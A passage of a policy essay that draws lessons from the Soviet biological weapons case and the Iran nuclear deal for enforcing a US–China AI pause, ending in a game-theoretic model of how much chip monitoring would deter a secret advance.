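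The United States weakened its case by also accusing Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, found no good evidence for this. Roberts writes that many allies concluded from the episode that Washington could not be trusted to get its evidence right. He adds that other governments may find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to help punish a violator.

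Meselson told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account. He changed his mind only after Russia let his team into the city in 1992 and 1993. Tissue samples showed that the victims had inhaled anthrax, and nearly all of them had been in a narrow band downwind of Compound 19. He published these findings in 1994, 15 years after the accident. He still estimated the release at a gram or less, which defensive research might explain. American analysts insisted that it must have been pounds.

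The Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, but no government took the matter to the Security Council. The accident led the Soviet military to stop making anthrax in Sverdlovsk, but it then built a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region, later said he had trusted an order to scrap production but then learned that the laboratories had moved.

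### What a defector revealed

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain and described the organisation. The American accusations of the 1980s, which many scientists had thought exaggerated, turned out to have understated the programme. Britain and the United States now had much better evidence of the violation, some 14 years after it began.

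They did not use it publicly. President Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta five weeks later and did not mention it. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, notes that they had other pressing business, including the future of Germany and Gorbachev's weakening hold on power.

According to Kremlin papers that Hoffman obtained, the Soviet foreign ministry suggested in January 1990 telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation, and exchanging some information with the United States. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. The foreign ministry withdrew the idea the next day. A government that has denied cheating for 15 years can't quietly return to compliance, because explaining what it is dismantling means admitting that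 it lied.

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Three days later James Baker, the US Secretary of State, raised it with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in a limousine with only two interpreters. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be so but would check. On 1 August he spoke from prepared notes that read "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg counts up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 that senior British and American officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close the programme, without success.

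The private pressure produced one concession, a first visit by British and American experts to parts of the complex in January 1991. The experts came away more suspicious than before. The Soviet Union lost no trade, credit or treaty over the affair. The allies probably feared that a public accusation would help the hardliners who tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August. According to Leitenberg, the programme continued until at least March 1992.

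### An admission, and laboratories that stayed closed

Yeltsin became the leader of an independent Russia when the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991. In February 1992 he told Bush privately that the American accusations were true, and in May he said so in a newspaper interview. He promised to close the programme and issued a decree in April committing Russia to the convention.

Leitenberg writes that the United States forced this admission. That may be right, but Yeltsin also had his own reasons. He believed the KGB and the military had lied to him about Sverdlovsk, and he was exposing the crimes of a government he had helped bring down.

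The officers who had run the programme kept their posts. More defectors reported that the work was continuing, and in September 1992 Britain and the United States got Russia to sign a Trilateral Statement that promised access to the defence ministry's biological facilities. Russian negotiators then argued over the terms until the talks ended in 1996. President Clinton and his officials appealed to Yeltsin several times, but Leitenberg records no sanction. If Yeltsin could not make his generals obey a decree, a penalty on Russia as a whole might not have made them comply either.

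Aid achieved more, because American and European programmes paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, and the foreigners who came with the money could see what the staff were doing. The three main military laboratories stayed closed to foreigners. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, the Russian government withdrew its admission that the Soviet programme had been offensive, and has since maintained that it was purely defensive.

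### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé described this problem in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", before the convention existed. In a passage that Roberts quotes, he argued that even a very good inspection system won't deter a country that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Governments should therefore study how a violator might escape punishment as carefully as they study how it might avoid detection.

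Iklé doubted that most of the available responses to violations would work. He thought a threat merely to restore the earlier military balance would deter few cheats, because a cheat would reason, "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter violations, he wrote, the injured countries must be visibly ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

| Response | What Iklé expected | What happened in the Soviet case |
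|---|---|---|
| World opinion | Little effect, because people soon forget | Scientists and allies disputed the evidence for years |
| Political and economic sanctions | Hard to sustain, and weakest against bold violators | Private protests, while summits continued |
| Restoring the military balance | A limited deterrent | The United States did not resume making biological weapons |
| Going further than restoring the balance | The most effective deterrent, but costly | Leitenberg and Hoffman record none |

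The third row follows from Nixon's decision. The United States could safely give up biological weapons because it had no use for them, but for the same reason it couldn't credibly threaten to build them again. In an AI pause, the compliant side could make a more credible threat, since it would gain a great deal from resuming work on advanced models.

In the earlier example, compliance was worth 6, unanswered cheating 10, and cheating that the others caught in time 2. If a cheat who is caught only has to issue denials and receive a few ambassadors, its payoff may fall only to 9. Cheating is then better than compliance even if detection is certain, so better inspection can't deter it without a stronger response.

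The Soviet case supports Iklé most clearly after October 1989. Until then, weak evidence could explain the lack of punishment, but afterwards the two governments had a senior insider's account and still imposed no penalty. They had the means to do so, because the Soviet Union badly wanted Western goodwill and credit, but they had larger aims. Iklé had predicted this too, writing that an injured country might not want to jeopardise "long-term policies which seem more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion".

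The violation also went unpunished partly because it did not seem to threaten the United States very directly. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet delivery systems for biological weapons could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and Washington still had its nuclear deterrent. Roberts observes that when cheating does not put a treaty's other members at real risk, they may not form a coalition to punish it. A secret advance in AI would alarm rivals far more if they thought it could be decisive. They would then be more willing to respond than Bush and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, were in 1990, but they might have only months to do so. The Soviet programme, by contrast, ran for about 17 years in breach of the convention without changing the balance of power.

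### The protocol that failed in 2001

The discoveries in Russia and Iraq persuaded the convention's members to negotiate a protocol on compliance. By the spring of 2001 they had a draft under which countries would declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. A new international organisation would run the system.

The United States rejected the draft that July. It argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat, because permitted and forbidden work look alike, and that visitors might learn secrets about American biodefence and American drug companies' products. In December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the members' review conference broke up without agreement.

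The Soviet record partly supports both sides of this dispute. The experts who visited in January 1991 saw enough to be suspicious but did not get Moscow to admit anything, much as the American critics would have predicted. But a right to investigate might have settled the Sverdlovsk dispute within months, since Meselson needed only tissue samples, interviews and wind records to establish how the victims had caught the disease. Inspectors had more success for a time under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, partly because uranium is easier to measure than the purpose of a laboratory. The protocol would also have left Iklé's question largely unanswered, because any serious punishment would still have depended on governments and the Security Council.

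In 2022 Russia became the first country to bring a formal complaint to the UN Security Council under the convention, accusing the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour. Later that year the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it, including on compliance and verification. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system, a marked change from the American position in 2001.

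Little has come of these efforts so far. On 7 December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the working group in Geneva that the convention still has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). He credited the treaty with helping to prevent a biological catastrophe for more than 50 years. It may have done so even without enforcement, because a government that, like Nixon's, sees no military use for such weapons needs no penalty to keep it from building them.

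## The Iran nuclear deal: breakout time, automatic sanctions and force

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the other governments lifted sanctions they had imposed because of it. The agreement provided for inspectors and penalties, both of which the Biological Weapons Convention lacked, and the negotiators calculated how many months of warning they would have if Iran broke it. Iran insists that its programme is peaceful, but Western governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

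### A year of warning

Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, to a few percent for power stations and about 90 percent for weapons. Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the weapon would take additional time, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* explains.

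Before the deal, Iran's breakout time was two to three months, and the negotiators wanted at least a year. Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) a country runs, how efficient they are, how much enriched uranium the country has and how highly enriched that uranium is. The deal limited all four. An overview by US Senator Manchin's office lists the main terms.

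| Limit on Iran | Duration |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 centrifuges enriching uranium, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Only first-generation centrifuges for enrichment | 10 years |
| 300 kg of enriched uranium, down from 10,000 kg | 15 years |
| No enrichment above 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| No enrichment at Fordow, the second plant | 15 years |

Iran had been running about 10,200 centrifuges. Halving that number alone would only have doubled the breakout time, to four to six months, so the remaining increase to one year had to come mainly from the smaller stockpile.

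Supporters of the deal described the one-year breakout time as a buffer in which other governments could respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*. IAEA guidelines call for monthly inspections of highly enriched uranium. If an inspection catches a breakout in its first month, a 12-month breakout time leaves 11 months for diplomacy, sanctions or military action. A three-month breakout time leaves two, and a country that needs only a week could finish between inspections. An AI pause needs a similar calculation of how long governments would have to respond, but the numbers are much less certain.

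The one-year estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared plants. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, thought that Iran would probably use secret ones, because inspectors would almost certainly notice a breakout at a declared site. American and IAEA officials were confident that they could detect either. The critics' stronger objection was that the limits would expire. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that breakout time would fall to about 10 weeks in the deal's 13th year, even if Iran complied fully.

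### Sanctions that no veto could stop

The Soviet Union could have vetoed any Security Council action over its biological weapons. Russia and China could likewise have vetoed new sanctions on Iran. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, avoided this problem by making the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted instead of whether to restore them. Diplomats called the procedure "snapback". Just Security, a legal journal, and FDD (2020), a Washington think tank, describe how it worked:

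1. A country taking part in the deal notified the Council of "significant nonperformance of commitments".
2. Any Council member could then propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody did so within 10 days, the Council's president had to propose one.
3. The Council had 30 days from the notification to adopt the resolution, and any permanent member could veto it.
4. If the Council had not adopted it by then, the old UN sanctions came back into force.

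Any one of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) could therefore restore the sanctions by complaining and then vetoing the resolution. Suppose each member independently had an 80 percent chance of wanting to punish a violation. The chance that none would veto new sanctions is only 33 percent, while the chance that at least one would use snapback is more than 99.9 percent. Real governments don't decide independently, but snapback's advantage is still large.

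Snapback had weaknesses too. A government could legally restore the sanctions but could not make Russia or China enforce them. Snapback was also poorly suited to punishing small violations, because it brought back all the earlier UN restrictions and left Iran with much less reason to stay in the deal. The procedure was due to expire in October 2025.

### The United States leaves

Iran had to cut back its nuclear program before the other governments waived their sanctions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016) reports that the IAEA certified that Iran had eliminated 98 percent of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges by 16 January 2016. Iran needed years to rebuild what it had given up, while a US president could reimpose American sanctions with a signature.

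President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. He objected that it did not limit Iran's ballistic missiles or its support for armed groups, and he did not believe Iran's intentions were peaceful. Inspectors were still certifying Iran's compliance in February 2019, according to the encyclopedia article *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231*. In January 2019, American intelligence agencies also credited Iran's "continued implementation" of the deal with lengthening its breakout time to about a year, as the Arms Control Association (2021) notes.

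Iran kept to the limits for a year after the withdrawal. On 8 May 2019 it announced that it would stop observing some of them, and would go further in 60 days unless it got protection from American sanctions.

| Date | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| Before the deal | 2–3 months |
| January 2019 | About 12 months |
| December 2020 | 3–4 months |
| March 2022 | As little as a week |
| May 2025 | Probably less than a week |

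The last two figures come from American officials cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). KEYT reported that Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, gave Congress a slightly longer estimate of "about 12 days".

State Department officials thought that returning to the deal would not have restored the full year of breakout time, because Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. Iran could ship uranium abroad or dismantle machines, but its engineers would remember what they had learned. Similarly, a company that broke an AI pause could delete a model but keep the better training method it had discovered.

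The year of warning was designed for a sudden dash for a bomb, but Iran moved in stages and announced many of them. More than six years passed between its first announced breach and the return of UN sanctions. Britain, France and Germany started the deal's dispute procedure early in 2020, hoping to save the agreement, but did not trigger snapback then. They had some reason to wait, because the United States might have rejoined and using snapback early would probably have destroyed what remained of the deal. But Iran could reasonably conclude that no single step would bring the full penalty.

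### Who defected

The United States defected first, since it reimposed sanctions while inspectors and its own intelligence agencies were finding that Iran complied. It may still have had a good reason to leave, as critics could argue that a deal with expiring limits was not worth keeping.

Iran began breaching the deal in response to the American withdrawal, but its breaches went much further than a proportionate response. Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and had no credible civilian use for the amount it produced. In June 2025 the IAEA's board also found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement, a separate obligation that still applied after the United States left the deal.

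The deal set out an elaborate penalty for Iran but none for a government that left while Iran was complying. Iran's main way to retaliate was to break the limits. The US withdrawal also weakened deterrence. In the earlier example of a pause, compliance was worth 6, and a 50 percent chance of being caught in time was enough to deter cheating. If the most powerful enforcer imposes sanctions anyway, compliance may be worth only 3, and the chance of being caught must rise to 88 percent. If the value of compliance falls to 2, a party has no reason to comply even if cheating is certain to be caught, because complying leaves it as badly off as being punished.

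The other governments had not yet restored their sanctions, which may explain why Iran waited a year and then moved gradually. Meanwhile, the United States had lost much of its legal power to punish Iran through the UN. In August 2020 it tried to trigger snapback, and Kelly Craft, the American ambassador to the UN, claimed an "explicit right" to do so in *Letter dated 21 August 2020* (Craft, 2020). The United States argued that Resolution 2231 listed it as a participant. Most Council members replied that it was no longer one, and the sanctions did not return.

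An AI pause would face the same danger if it relied on one country to punish violations, especially if a newly elected leader could withdraw that country from the agreement. The other members would need either a way to penalize the enforcer for leaving or enough benefit from the agreement to continue without that country.

### Bombing as enforcement

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, one day after the IAEA board's finding and while Iran and the United States were still negotiating a new agreement. The United States then joined the attack, bombing nuclear sites. Neither attacker was a party to the deal, since Israel had never joined and the United States had left.

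The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Sanctions had never done anything comparable. But Iran has since refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. On the eve of the war, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which its director general, Rafael Grossi, said could be enough for up to 10 bombs. Inspectors have been unable to verify the stockpile since.

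Inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the strikes began, but they cancelled and have never seen it. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The strikes greatly reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium but also made its breakout time much harder to estimate.

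Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, but the Council rejected it on 26 September, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned two days later. The procedure had worked despite objections from two permanent members, though opponents argued that the Europeans had failed to meet their own commitments after 2018. Iran's currency fell and food prices rose, but Iran did not readmit inspectors to the bombed sites.

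The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In a memorandum signed on 17 June, Iran agreed at least to dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States agreed to waive sanctions but not to end them permanently, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). A week later, Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States was still launching strikes in November, according to Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026).

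Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that inspectors had noticed regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran is thought to keep its enriched uranium. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Inspectors had examined only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter.

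It is unclear how well the threat of force deterred Iran before 2025. Iran is not known to have built a bomb, and fear of an attack may have been one reason, but the threat did not stop it from coming within about a week of having the material for one. The United States and Israel have since proved that they are willing to strike, but American politicians have also seen that war is expensive and could lose them votes. The Pentagon puts its spending on the 2026 war at $48.3 billion. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the Republican defeat in the November elections, though Trump said that he would "do it again". The Arms Control Association expects further escalation to be unlikely because of resistance from both American parties. If Iranian leaders agree, they have less reason to fear an attack over a new violation than they did in 2025.

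### Why inspection can be dangerous

Iran's government says it cannot accept normal inspections while it is under threat of attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of fear is the main obstacle to arms control. Two rivals could usually save money by agreeing not to arm, and either could prove its compliance by letting the other inspect it. But inspectors may also see things that would help the other side win a war, a problem the paper calls the trade-off between transparency and security.

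In their model, one state can secretly arm and the other monitors it. A period of secret work costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state detects the attempt with probability τ. A successful cheat gains W compared with what it would get after being punished. Compliance earns it a reward of up to S, which it loses if the cheating comes to light, as it always does on success. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the state complies if

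[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λW − k.

The left side is the expected loss of the reward, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. With a reward of 10, a prize of 50 and a cost of 1, the monitoring state needs a 33 percent chance of detecting an unfinished attempt to deter cheating if secret work has a 10 percent chance of success in each period. If the chance of success is 20 percent, it needs an 88 percent chance of detection, so faster weapons programmes need much closer monitoring.

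This gives a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, because the monitoring state learns more about its rival's weaknesses as openness increases, and beyond some point it would rather attack than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. Otherwise, any monitoring thorough enough for the monitored state to prove that it is complying would leave the monitoring state unable to prove that it won't attack.

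Coe and Vaynman conclude that when inspections reveal no militarily useful information, an agreement is always possible, no matter how tempting cheating is or how slow the response. With perfect monitoring, the other side learns of a violation at once and responds as well as it would have without an agreement, so neither side loses anything by trying one. This assumes that the injured state does respond, which Britain and the United States largely failed to do over Soviet biological weapons.

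Their best evidence comes from Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the offices of the organisation that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to investigate that organisation, because it had also hidden the programmes. The United States was meanwhile trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American forces later captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discussed the danger inspections posed to the regime. American leaders took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and invaded in 2003.

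The theory also helps to explain which weapons states agree to limit. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it couldn't accept them at its own factories. The United States and the Soviet Union made a treaty in 1987, after American officials designed a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones.

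Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases matter, but not that the trade-off caused that spending. Other causes also affected some of the cases. For example, Gorbachev's wider reforms made the Soviet Union more willing to accept inspectors around the time the new sensor made them safer to accept.

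The Iran deal let inspectors closely monitor reactors and centrifuge plants but gave them no regular access to military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics disliked this omission. Coe and Vaynman, writing while the deal was still partly working, used their theory to explain it. They argued that visits to those bases might have given the United States useful targets. Enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors could learn a great deal there without seeing many other secrets.

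Iran itself told the IAEA's members in November 2026 that inspection data could reach the United States, which sits on the agency's board, and help it plan attacks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). It cited an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Its envoy, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the state broadcaster Press TV.

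The timing supports the theory, since Iran admitted inspectors to its enrichment plants for years and shut them out after its enemies bombed those plants. But there is no public evidence that the attackers used the IAEA's data to choose their targets, and the main sites were already well known. Iran might also be keeping inspectors out to preserve a secret option to build a bomb, or to bargain with a stockpile that nobody can find. A lasting ceasefire would help distinguish these explanations, because a government that feared only an attack should then readmit inspectors. The June ceasefire broke down after three weeks, which was too short a time to test this.

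Isfahan is an especially difficult case because inspectors need to find out where the uranium is, which is also what an attacker would most want to know. The American missile sensor worked because it could reveal the fact that both sides needed without revealing the secrets around it. No instrument can do that when the location of the material is itself the secret. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying, but Iran's inspectorate is already an international body, the IAEA, and Iran doesn't trust it to keep information from Washington.

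AI inspectors might have an easier task in this respect, since large data centres are hard to hide and a rival probably knows where most of them are. But the same buildings may run commercial services, military systems and secret research, which makes them difficult to inspect. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the general problem that states want to restrict a military technology without giving up its civilian uses. An instrument that reported only whether chips were training a new model would expose much less than a team of foreign engineers. However, a government that had threatened to bomb or sabotage its rival's data centres would struggle to persuade that rival to accept even the instrument.

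## A modelled US–China pause: how much monitoring deters a secret advance

Plan A is a proposed deal under which American and Chinese inspectors would audit almost every AI chip in each other's countries. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, published it in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

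In the modelled scenario, the US and China reach an agreement in 2029 and stop new training runs for about six months. From the early 2030s they let AI advance again under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. In 2035 they pause AI development at the level of the best human experts, use AI systems of that level to work on safety for five years, and resume development in 2040.

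According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, so few companies design AI chips and so few factories make them that the two governments could begin verification by posting inspectors at each one and restricting sales to licensed customers. They would then trace chips already in use through sales records and searches for very large data centres, and move them to licensed sites that the other side can audit. Buyers would need permission to resell chips, and the chips would eventually carry software that lets either government halt them, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes. Under the plan, nearly all AI research would also be public, so anyone could read the algorithms, code and records of experiments, but the models themselves would stay inside guarded buildings. A company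 that wanted to run a forbidden experiment at a licensed site would then have to fool outsiders reading its research as well as the auditors.

The authors expect to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and they calculate that a country hiding the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That detection rate may be optimistic. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 were equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's compute. Inspectors could not trace smuggled chips through Nvidia's customer records. However, many of these chips are probably in large data centres that China could declare or that satellites could find, so Epoch's figure is not an estimate of what China could hide.

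In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration, the monitoring hardware and the people who settle disputes. He also argues that verification can't explain why either country would keep accepting the deal as technology and relative power change. Gan partly answers this with a game in which both countries join voluntarily, pay for the monitoring and can cheat.

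### The payoffs

The game covers one round of decisions. The leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring up front, and each then chooses to pause or to advance in secret without knowing the other's choice. If only one country advances and the monitoring detects it in time, the other can restart its own programme or keep waiting.

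Each country values survival at Y, whoever ends up in control, and strategic control at an additional Z. If both pause or both race, each expects half the value of control. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by c, and pausing lowers it by d. The chance of catastrophe is p₀ if neither country advances, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do, and a catastrophe destroys both Y and Z. In the baseline, Y is 1, Z is 4, c is 0.8 and d is 0.2, while p₀, p₁ and p₂ are 10, 20 and 40 percent.

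| Outcome for a country | Payoff | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | (1 − p₀)(Y + Z/2) − d | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It advances and the other never responds | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race | (1 − p₂)(Y + Z/2) − c | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the modelled pause is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that advances gets a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival also advances.

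The only punishment in the game is that the injured country restarts. A cheat will believe this threat only if a race is better for the injured country than waiting, which requires

(1 − p₂)Z/2 > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

The left side is the control it wins back by racing, and the right side is the extra cost and danger. In the baseline these are 1.2 and 0.8, so the threat is credible. If the other numbers stay the same, it stops being credible once the risk of catastrophe in a race is above 53 percent. A government that fears AI that much would rather let its rival get ahead than make the danger worse, and a rival that knows this can cheat without expecting a response. The governments most worried about AI may therefore be the least able to enforce a pause by threatening to resume.

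### The price of deterrence

Suppose that monitoring exposes a secret programme m times a month on average, at random moments, and that the other country has w months in which to respond. The chance that it learns of the programme in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat that the other country catches gets 1.0, and one that it does not catch gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

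Rearranging gives e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, so the least monitoring that deters is

m = ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

With a window of 12 months, this is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. That gives only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. This is enough to deter cheating because a country gains just 0.7 over compliance if it cheats successfully, but loses 1.5 if the other country catches it. The simpler rule for when cheating is no longer worthwhile, (G − H)/(G − K), gives the same 32 percent.

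But a country that cheats anyway will succeed 68 percent of the time. This level of monitoring therefore protects a country only if its rival calculates as Gan assumes. It may not deter a leader who is overconfident, or who wants control more than foreign analysts realise. To reduce the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent, the two countries would need 0.19 findings a month, six times as many.

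The two countries wouldn't accept that much monitoring. Each unit lowers a country's payoff by 27 in the baseline, so the minimum of 0.032 lowers it by 0.86. A country gains 1.5 if both pause instead of racing, so it will accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. Even if both countries monitored at that level, a breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed 51 percent of the time.

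An agreement is possible only if both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

### Why the window shrinks

The United States' time to respond to a secret Chinese programme is the time that programme needs to catch up, minus any delay in restarting American work. In Gan's baseline, where China starts six months behind and relies heavily on copying, catching up takes 12 months. During a joint pause the capability gap stays the same, but both countries keep building data centres. Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A secret programme launched later in the pause therefore starts with more chips and catches up sooner.

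| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings needed per month | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In the model, a race is worth 1.0. The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that each country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost 1.8 to protect a gain of 1.5.

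Diplomats could easily miss this if they judged the agreement by comparing the two countries' best models, because that gap would be the same in month 24 as on the first day. A fixed deadline for detecting cheating would also become too lax. A one-year deadline is just adequate at the start, but if China began a secret programme in month 12, it would catch up in 8.6 months, and inspectors who found the programme after ten months would be too late.

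The speed of AI progress has little effect on how long the agreement lasts. When Gan lengthens the transition from automated engineering to superhuman science from 18 months to 36, the agreement lasts until month 19.1. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. A treaty that also froze the number of chips would remove this time limit.

### Buying time

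Cheaper monitoring extends the agreement more than any other change in the table.

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

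If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last beyond month 31.8 in a longer pause. The game ends at that month because Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and a secret programme launched any later could not catch up before the scheduled restart. But if monitoring costs 74 percent more than Gan assumes, the agreement can't start at all.

The window has to be at least 6.89 months and the follower catches up in 12, so a leader that needs more than about five months to restart could not support the agreement even on the first day. The United States took almost eight months to resume atmospheric nuclear tests after the Soviet Union did so in 1961. An AI developer could probably restart much faster if its data centres were still running and its researchers had stayed, but it might not if those researchers had spent three years on other work.

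The safety research also helps deter cheating. Gan's follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's speed. If the agreement commits it to match the leader, and inspectors verify this, the simulated chance of catastrophe over a 36-month joint pause falls from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a reduction of about a third. Applying the same reduction to the game's 10 percent risk gives 6.8 percent, and the value of mutual restraint rises from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and both countries willing to pay more for monitoring, which together lower the necessary window to 5.44 months. The gain remains as long as checking the safety work adds less than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring. These figures are only a rough guide, because Gan applies a simulated reduction to a risk he chose for illustration.

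### Rivals of equal strength

All the followers in this table start six months behind. Those that depend less on copying catch up faster, which leaves less time to respond.

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
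| 71% | 6.0 months | Never starts |
| 100% | 4.4 months | Never starts |

Parrack's estimates of Chinese compute implied a catch-up time of 7 to 8.5 months. By rough interpolation, an agreement with such a rival could last from less than a month to about six months. Halving the cost of monitoring would reduce the necessary window to 3.45 months, and even a follower with as much compute as the leader could then enter an agreement.

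If the two countries are level in capability as well, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, and no amount of monitoring can catch it before that. The question then becomes how big a lead would be decisive. Suppose that it takes a secret programme 12 months at full speed to gain such a lead at the start of the pause. After d months of pause, it takes

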